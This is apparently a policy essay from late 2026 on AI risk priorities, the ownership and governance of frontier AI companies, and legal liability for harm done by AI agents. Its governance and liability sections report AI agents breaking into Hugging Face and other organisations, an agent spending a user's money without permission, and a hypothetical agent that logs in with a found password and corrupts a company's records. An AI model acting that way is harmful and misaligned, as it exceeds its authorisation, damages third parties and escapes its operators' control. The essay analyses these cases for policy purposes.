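American policy in 2023 suggests that attention to loss of control did not displace present concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on issues such as deepfakes and workers' rights. These bills show little more than continued interest, because introducing a bill takes much less time than passing one.

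Narayanan once made the distraction argument, but he wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about both individuals' opinions and the groups that try to influence policy. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgment, but he is a critic of existential-risk estimates and so has little reason to be generous to the safety campaigners.

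His point helps to explain why lawmakers don't simply divide their time between the two subjects. At the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, the same senators heard Ohm ask for strict liability and Hobbhahn ask for mandatory evaluations. A discussion of a runaway agent can cover both loss of control and accountability, but it is harder to cover both when discussing discrimination in hiring.

National security may compete more strongly for that time than loss of control does. The trade publication TechTarget argues this in its account of a 2026 survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The survey asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They answered the same questions several times and saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds, a process called the Delphi method. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing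 a catastrophe if things continue as they are.

Five risks stayed above 10% even if people made greater efforts to reduce them:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

People who put accountability first have discussed the last three for years. The experts evidently didn't see catastrophe and social harm as competing subjects.

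But the survey counted events much less severe than extinction as catastrophes. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would more than $100 billion in economic losses, about 0.3% of what the United States produces in a year. A moderate rise in unemployment could cost that much. These percentages therefore can't be compared with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

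TechTarget contrasts the experts' broad concerns with what governments have done. The Trump administration arranged for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models after reports of how well Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. TechTarget argues that governments respond quickly to security threats because security agencies already handle them, whereas no one is clearly responsible for issues such as fairness or lost jobs. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one executive order and interviews with people in the industry, some of whom sell AI governance services. If it is right, people who worry about discrimination would gain little from persuading others to stop talking about loss of control, because governments would still deal with cyberattacks first.

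### Verdicts and missing tests

None of the four claims has good support.

| Claim | State of the evidence | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Refuted for brief exposure to headlines; untested for years of coverage | Have people divide a fixed budget among AI risks, after months of different news |
| Research | Untested; the two communities are separate, but nobody has shown that one grew at the other's expense | Follow researchers and doctoral students who changed subject, and ask why |
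| Money | Untested; some grants from 2023 count weakly against it | Compare funders that took up AI safety with similar ones that didn't |
| Lawmakers' time | Unsupported as a general claim; the 2023 British summit is a partial exception | Count hearings, staff and votes on each subject before and after major warnings |

Most of the information for the last two tests is already public. Many foundations list their grants, and legislatures publish their agendas, so a small team could do much of the work in a few months. Company budgets are the main exception, and an important one, because companies employ so many of the people who could work on either problem.

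## Who should own the companies that build frontier AI

A company's leaders decide how it divides its safety budget, how fast it trains new models and when it tells victims about an incident, so people who disagree about those decisions also disagree about who should choose the leaders. The disagreement became practical in 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record, and Senator Sanders and President Trump both floated plans for Americans to own part of the industry.

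### Shares, votes and board seats

A share usually comes with a claim on the company's profits and one vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and can dismiss her. But a company can give some shares more votes than others. Suppose it has 100 shares, and the founder's ten shares carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and can choose the whole board.

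Meta has two classes of stock. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of the company's stock but had about 61% of the votes. An investor who disliked his plans for AI could therefore sell her shares but couldn't vote him out. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, also has two classes of stock. They give Elon Musk significant voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

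OpenAI separates financial stakes from voting power for a different purpose. After it restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. Yet the foundation appoints every director. The business is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a commitment that, on safety and security, the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

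Legal power over a board doesn't guarantee control of the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's earlier non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no seat on the board but had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

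Anthropic's structure is the most elaborate. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised five months earlier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the end of the first day of trading, on 19 November, the price was just over $97. The buyers got a claim on future profits and very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

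| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
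| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, so they own part of Anthropic, a competitor, but have no vote in it. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company, but they would keep their 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

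Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and should balance the public's interests against those of investors. The trust chooses a majority of the company's directors, and the founders can't use their share to elect those directors. One trustee seat is empty. The current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security.

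The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect directors who would. Others can also overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's lawyers as saying that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, which fits the trustees' backgrounds.

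The trust therefore matters most if the founders and the employees disagree. If both want to take a risk, they may be able to defeat the trustees. If the founders wanted to take it and the employees refused, the trustees would be in a strong position, because the employees' support could keep a dismissal of the founders from being reversed. OpenAI's board lacked that support in 2023, when the staff opposed its dismissal of Sam Altman.

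The public benefit purpose is also hard for outsiders to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly, and in a listed company those suing must together own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital harmed by an Anthropic model could sue for the damage, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit purpose unless it owned enough stock.

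On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training of its systems for as long as necessary and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz thinks the filing shows that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally and will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks it shows that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The business pressure is large. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company that must pay such bills whether or not it releases a new model has a strong reason to release one, regardless of who elects its directors.

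These arrangements did not prevent the agent incidents. OpenAI's directors had to put safety first when deciding safety questions, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. Three Anthropic models breached three organisations while the trust was in place. The structures may still be useful, since nobody knows how Meta or xAI would have compared if they had searched their records as thoroughly. But the failures mostly involved monitoring, test design and slow reporting, and a trustee who meets the directors a few times a year is unlikely to notice that a monitor is off.

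### What Washington did without owning a share

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful military use of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation under another law.

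As a customer, the government could threaten Anthropic's business but could not make it drop the two exceptions. The Commerce Department was more effective in June, when its order on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone at about 90 minutes' notice. A shareholder with 50% of the votes would have struggled to act so quickly, because it would have needed to call a meeting or persuade the directors.

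The government can already stop the release of a model in an emergency, at least when export controls apply. Ownership would mainly add a share of the profits, access to board discussions, and the power to tell a company what to do as well as what not to do. The Pentagon dispute shows the risk of that last power. The government was asking Anthropic to remove restrictions, including one on weapons that act without human involvement. If the government had held a majority of the company's votes in February, it could have chosen directors who would remove them.

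### Five ways to give the public a stake

| Proposal | Who gets the money | Who gets the vote | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | The public, if Congress approves the payments | A seven-member commission with half the votes | Uncertain; it could block a reckless plan but might not be able to slow the whole industry |
| Minority stake | The Treasury, a fund or individual accounts | Usually the existing directors | Close to none |
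| Golden share | Existing shareholders | Officials, on a short list of decisions | Reduces it if the list includes safety and every leading developer is covered |
| Nationalisation | The Treasury, after it has paid the owners | The president's appointees | Ends the domestic race if it covers every developer; leaves misalignment as it was |
| Public computing | Users, through lower prices | A public board, over its own machines | Helps safety researchers, but adds capacity |

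### How Sanders's fund would take the stock

Sanders put his plan into a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. The bill had no official cosponsors, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), and a Republican Congress was never likely to pass it. His plan is still the most detailed one for public ownership, and any similar plan would face most of the same difficulties.

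Companies would pay what the bill calls a tax in new shares, not cash, issuing them until the Treasury held 50% of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis from a centre-right institute, gives a simple example. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. Someone who owned ten of the original shares would still have ten, but their stake would fall from 10% of the company to 5%. Taxpayers would pay nothing for the government's half, while existing owners, who include pension savers as well as billionaires, would lose half the value of their holdings.

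The same rule would apply to all shares issued later, including those that employees receive as pay. For each share a company gave an engineer, it would have to give the fund another.

Bernie Sanders' AI "tax" plan would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level that today's frontier models exceed. Chip makers would therefore qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls the number of "AI companies" massive and describes this as one of several practical problems.

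A company with other business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. The AI company could not lend to, own part of, share a director with or form a joint venture with a business outside AI. An entity with any other business could not hold the AI company. Google would have to separate its AI laboratory from its search engine, and SpaceX would have to separate its models from its rockets. Read literally, the rule on who can hold an AI company would also force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic. Companies usually take many months to spin off even one division, so 90 days looks unrealistic.

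The legal basis is uncertain too. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports a tax in stock, cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The precedent shows that a tax need not be in money. But Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, and they gave it no control over a business. Shareholders would surely argue that taking half of a company's stock, and half the votes with it, is confiscation.

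### Who would vote the public's half

A commission of seven would cast the fund's votes. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up lists of candidates, the president would appoint members from those lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, though Trump has dismissed members of other commissions who had similar protection.

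*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Exactly half the votes is enough to block a decision. It isn't quite enough to pass one against united opposition, but some shareholders never vote, so it would usually be a majority of the votes cast.

Anthropic has one founders' share, and the bill's rule about classes would require a second for the government. If the two shares split the founders' 50.1%, the fund would have 25.05% from that class and 24.95% from its half of Class A, for a total of 50%. Anthropic also has one trust share, and the government would get a second one of those too. The trust and the commission would then have equal power to choose the majority of the board, and the bill has no rule for a tie.

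The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. Public safety presumably includes preventing loss of control, but the bill doesn't rank the goals. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders promises a commissioner with expertise in AI safety. The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so someone with no background in AI safety could qualify.

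The clause that matters more for loss of control bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has "the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. An investor that held half of every laboratory would be unusually well placed to end the race between them, because it could vote for the same limit everywhere on the same day. But a common limit on the pace of development arguably has the effect the clause forbids. American Action Forum objects that the ban would be hard to enforce, because representatives with the same goals would tend to vote the same way. People who fear loss of control should worry instead that it would be enforced, since it could block a joint slowdown. Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow" AI, and an exception for safety limits would bring the bill much closer to giving them that.

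### The $1,000 cheque

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of the country's about 340 million people.

The payment depends on Congress each year. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value annually, after deducting the fund's running costs. Congress could appropriate less, or spend the money on hospitals and housing instead of cheques.

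The source of the $350 billion is also unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders told reporters it would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That would be 5% of their total value, whereas large American companies paid about 1.2% in 2025. At that rate the fund would collect $84 billion, or about $250 a person. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's filing has a section called "There Will Be No Dividends", so Anthropic would contribute nothing for now.

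Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to make up the difference by selling shares, but the bill text is looser and only prevents the payments from requiring a sale. If the fund did sell shares, it would reduce its voting power. Selling 5% of its shares every year would cut its stake in each company from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Until AI companies pay large dividends, the plan can't fully provide both the income and the control it promises.

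### Minority stakes and golden shares

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 9.9% in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants it had already promised the company. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Such a stake makes the directors more secure, because if 9.9% of the votes always support them, opponents need about 55% of the rest to win.

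OpenAI has discussed a stake of 5%. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public equity in principle but couldn't support 50%, Munis reports. A 5% stake is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of a company's value. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7 a year. Officials also disagree about who should get the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

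A government stake like the one in Intel would have little effect on safety. At Anthropic, 9.9% of the Class A shares would carry about 5% of the vote on general matters and no say in choosing most of the board. The stake might do some harm if ministers became reluctant to criticise a company whose share price they had boasted about.

A golden share carries a veto over a few decisions and no significant claim on profits. The government's share in U.S. Steel works this way. A golden share in a frontier developer could let officials block a sale of the company, the transfer of weights abroad, or a large training run that outside evaluators had not yet approved. Anthropic's trust already holds something similar, a single share with great power and no claim on profits, but it lets the trust choose board members rather than veto plans.

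Golden shares would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if every leading developer had one, because developers without one could keep racing. Each share would also be a private deal between a company and the administration in office. A law requiring every developer to undergo the same evaluation would reduce the risk as much, and would include published criteria and a right of appeal. The main advantage of a golden share is speed, because a willing company can issue one without waiting for Congress.

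### Buying a laboratory outright

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. At the closing price on its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, a third of what the federal government collects in a year. The $80 billion that investors paid for their shares is a small fraction of what the government would owe for the company. Taking OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as well would add to the cost, though Congress could pay less if it waited for a crash.

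If a government nationalised all its frontier AI companies, it would receive all the profits and voting rights, but it would also have to cover the losses and computing bills. Domestic companies would stop racing one another. The engineers would still not know how to make the models reliable, and some would leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If the government nationalised only one laboratory, the race would continue, and one of the competitors would be unable to go bankrupt.

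Critics of state control also fear what a president could do with such a laboratory. They have a point, especially about outside scrutiny. The California attorney general can sue OpenAI, but states have far less power over federal agencies. If the government had owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could also have kept the details secret on grounds of national security.

### A Tennessee Valley Authority for computing

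In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity in a poor region that private utilities had served badly. The government still owns it, and it funds itself from its sales. A similar authority for computing would build data centres and rent time on them to universities, public agencies and small companies. It would not change who owns OpenAI or Anthropic, so the public would benefit through cheaper access to computing instead of dividends.

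An academic who wants to study deception in a large model now depends on a company for access and often for computing time. A public authority could reserve part of its computing capacity for safety work and for auditors who check the companies' claims. It could also refuse to rent chips to anyone who won't accept outside tests.

But the existing proposals are tiny compared with the industry. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's lease commitments. Most of the authority's tenants would be unable to train a frontier model. If Congress made the authority large enough for that, it would add new developers to the race.

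The original Tennessee Valley Authority also shows that public ownership does not guarantee safety or independence. In 2008 a dam at one of its coal plants in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. In 2025 Trump dismissed several of its directors and left the board without a quorum.

### Whether a public owner would slow down

Opponents of public stakes argue that a government that profits from AI has less reason to restrain it. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute warned that the government could not stay neutral toward companies it partly owned.

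The federal government already takes $21 in corporate tax out of every $100 of profit a company earns. Under Sanders's plan it would also own half of the remaining $79, so its share would rise to $60.50. Voters would also easily see the loss from a slowdown. If a pause cut the value of the fund by a fifth, the promised cheque would shrink by about $200 a person, and voters would know whom to blame, but they would not see the disaster that the pause had prevented.

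American nuclear policy offers a precedent. For two decades the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics had concluded that promotion was weakening regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The commission had this conflict because it wanted the industry to succeed, even though it didn't own the commercial power stations.

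One argument for government ownership is that private shareholders profit from a risky model but bear almost none of the harm to outsiders, whereas a government's citizens share in both the profit and the harm. If a training run would earn $10 billion and cause $30 billion in expected damage to other people, private owners might approve it. A government that owned half of the company would gain $5 billion, but its citizens would suffer most of the damage, so it should refuse. This argument works only if officials take the expected damage as seriously as the income, and the Atomic Energy Commission's record suggests that they often don't.

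The conflict comes mostly from giving the same people control of the money and the votes. Sanders's commission would manage the fund, cast its votes and pay its own running costs out of the fund's assets. Congress could instead give a public fund shares that pay dividends but carry no votes, like those that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. It could give a separate safety body, with a fixed budget, the power to veto dangerous training runs. The fund's managers would have a strong reason to want AI companies to grow, but they couldn't stop the safety body from restricting them. Both the managers and the 340 million people expecting payments could still lobby Congress.

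## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

An AI company's products can harm people who have never dealt with the company. Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to trace late deliveries. An employee tells the agent to locate a missing sofa and to keep trying until it succeeds. The agent finds a password on a public web page, uses it to log in to a trucking company's database, and corrupts the records while searching them. The trucking company spends $200,000 restoring its records and loses $100,000 in business. It has no contract with the shop or with the developer whose model the agent runs on.

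The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, so the trucking company must rely on older and more general laws.

### What the trucking company must prove

The most obvious legal claim when an AI system causes harm is negligence. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, writes that such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

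The employee who gave the order is a poor target for a lawsuit. Telling software to keep trying is careless only if she had reason to think it would break into something, and she probably can't pay $300,000. Even if she was careless, employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work.

The shop chose the agent, connected it to the internet and let it work unsupervised. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a court might decide that a reasonable shop would have restricted it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, goes further, saying courts have consistently held that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. Businesses would be prudent to assume this, but it overstates their liability for negligence. The guide relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law,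 which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The shop therefore can't blame its agent as if it were a disobedient employee. But if the agent is only an instrument, the trucking company may have to show that the shop itself was careless. An employer must pay for harm caused by a careless employee even if the employer did nothing wrong, whereas a driver whose brakes fail without warning usually isn't negligent.

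The developer is the party most likely to have $300,000. The trucking company would argue that the developer knew its model could hack and should have stopped it from using other people's passwords. The company would have to show that a better safeguard would have prevented the login. The developer and the shop hold most of the records it would need to do so.

The type of injury is also a problem, because many American courts don't let strangers recover purely financial losses through negligence, and it is unsettled whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. Recovering the $100,000 in lost business is therefore doubtful, and even recovering the $200,000 might be. A court could also reduce the award if the trucking company's own staff had left the password online. If the company bore a fifth of the blame, an award of $300,000 would fall to $240,000.

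Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the care taken in making it. A product can be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous, because something went wrong when it was made, or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative was available. Here that might be an agent that stops and asks before using a password that its operator didn't supply. But a court would first have to accept that an AI model is a product. The rule against recovering purely financial losses also usually applies to product liability claims.

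The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, seems to fit the facts best. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. But intent would probably be hard to prove here, because the employee only wanted a sofa and the developer didn't know that the shop existed. It would be easier to prove if the agent had shown the employee its plan and she had approved it. A law based on intent can therefore be harder on a company that monitors its agents than on one that doesn't, unless a court finds that the second company deliberately avoided learning what its agents were doing.

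If the employee had instead ordered the break-in, she would clearly be liable, and the parties would dispute whether the developer should pay too. If several parties had modified an openly published model before the shop used it, the trucking company might struggle even to show whose change caused the damage. Participants in Keith's panel said existing law has no straightforward answer in either case.

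### How contracts move the bill

Dickinson Wright warns that one of the biggest developers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The trucking company never agreed to those terms, so they can't take away its claim, but they can still determine who ultimately pays.

Suppose a court holds the developer 70% responsible and the shop 30%. The trucking company collects $210,000 from the developer and $90,000 from the shop. But many software contracts require the customer to reimburse the supplier for claims that arise from the customer's use. With such a clause, the shop would owe the developer $210,000 and end up paying the full $300,000. If the shop then sued the developer for supplying a faulty agent, the contract might limit damages to the past year's fees, so a shop that pays $6,000 a year could recover at most $6,000.

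Contracts matter even more when the customer is the victim. Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Under the laws of nearly every US state, an order placed by software can bind the person using it, so the user may owe the hotel and have no claim against the developer.

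There is a reasonable case for making customers responsible for some things, since the shop decides what tasks to set and which accounts to connect, and the developer can't supervise millions of customers. But only the developer can inspect or change the model's tendencies. In theory, shops that bear the cost of accidents would pay less for a risky model, so the developer would still have a reason to make it safer, but few shops can tell how risky a model is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, complains that frontier developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies.

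### What courts have decided about chatbots

The clearest ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case over a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. He was a customer who had relied on the company's own website, so there was little doubt that the airline owed him a duty or that he had suffered a loss.

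*Garcia v. Character Technologies* matters more for developers. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product-liability claims proceed, accepting that the app could be a product where her complaint concerned its design. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

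In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after he died by suicide. The company blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent. If courts accept this defence, terms of use could limit claims for deaths as well as for lost money.

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, but the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. The judge found no evidence of negligence or damage and gave weight to the company's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Warnings to users do less to protect someone who never used the product. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (National Law Review, 2026) discusses a suit that may test this, Ashley St. Clair's case against xAI over deepfake images.

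These cases involve words and pictures that people saw, while the suits over the 2026 agent incidents raise the harder question of intent. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit. Dickinson Wright notes that the state computer-crime law, like the federal one, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct.

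### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. An agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, so courts would presumably ask whether the operator was. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley described the plan that way.

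Developers would face a stricter test and would be liable under both civil and criminal law if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

The furniture shop would probably not be guilty under this bill, because recklessness means ignoring a known risk. The developer probably couldn't deny knowing that its model can hack, because frontier developers test for this and often publish the results. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence claim, but a prosecutor could bring it. Some of Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. "Had reason to know" is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy says the bill would make company heads develop responsibly or "face prison time".

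Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act the following week. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The trucking company is one such third party. Accounts of the bill's scope differ. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats it as a bill about hacking, while Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, says it would help people harmed by AI systems more generally.

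The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how developers behave, as well as who wins in court. Suppose a developer's agents do $20 million of harm to strangers each year, and a $5 million safeguard would cut this to $8 million. Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard and owes nothing for the remaining $8 million. Under strict liability, it buys the safeguard and also pays the $8 million, so it has a reason to look for further safeguards or run fewer agents.

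The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier AI is dangerous enough for strict liability, which courts already apply to blasting and storing explosives. It adds that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Opponents fear that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said an earlier bill would set back American AI and the economy. The opponents' worry makes some economic sense, because a developer that pays for all the harm its products cause still can't charge for all their benefits.

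Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced that earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that it would define AI systems as products and void terms in user agreements that waive rights or unreasonably restrict liability. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system without permission or deliberately misused it, and the furniture shop did neither. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue. The summary doesn't mention companies, so the trucking company might need an attorney general to take up its case.

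| Measure | Who is liable | For what | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking | Recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers who knew or should have known of the danger | Not law |
| CLAIM Act | Mainly developers | Harm to third parties, though accounts of its scope differ | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft |
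| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who alter or misuse a system | Harm from AI products | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability | Not law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and importers in some cases | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | A defect, with no need to prove fault | Due to apply from 9 December |

All three American proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January unless the current Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and both majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.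 AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should include. Trump may be more willing to sign a liability bill than a licensing bill, since his administration says it relies on lawsuits, but his advisers also maintain that existing liability law is enough.

States could act sooner. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any party that shares the blame. If the furniture shop went bankrupt, the trucking company could then recover the full $300,000 from the developer, whose reimbursement clause would be of little use. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have considered protecting companies that follow recognised risk-management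 practices. Such protection would reward careful firms but give them little reason to go beyond those practices.

### What Europe kept and what it dropped

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, and therefore AI systems. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

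The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise from its own later updates, which suits products that change after they are sold. It can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The trucking company still could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. If the agent had deleted somebody's family photographs instead, that person could claim the cost of recovering them. Hugging Face could not claim either, and most of the agents that attacked it ran on a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

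The directive also keeps a defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. This could weaken the law where people who fear loss of control most want it to work, because the defence would best protect developers whose models behave unforeseeably. After the summer's incidents, developers would find it hard to argue that hacking by agents was unforeseeable.

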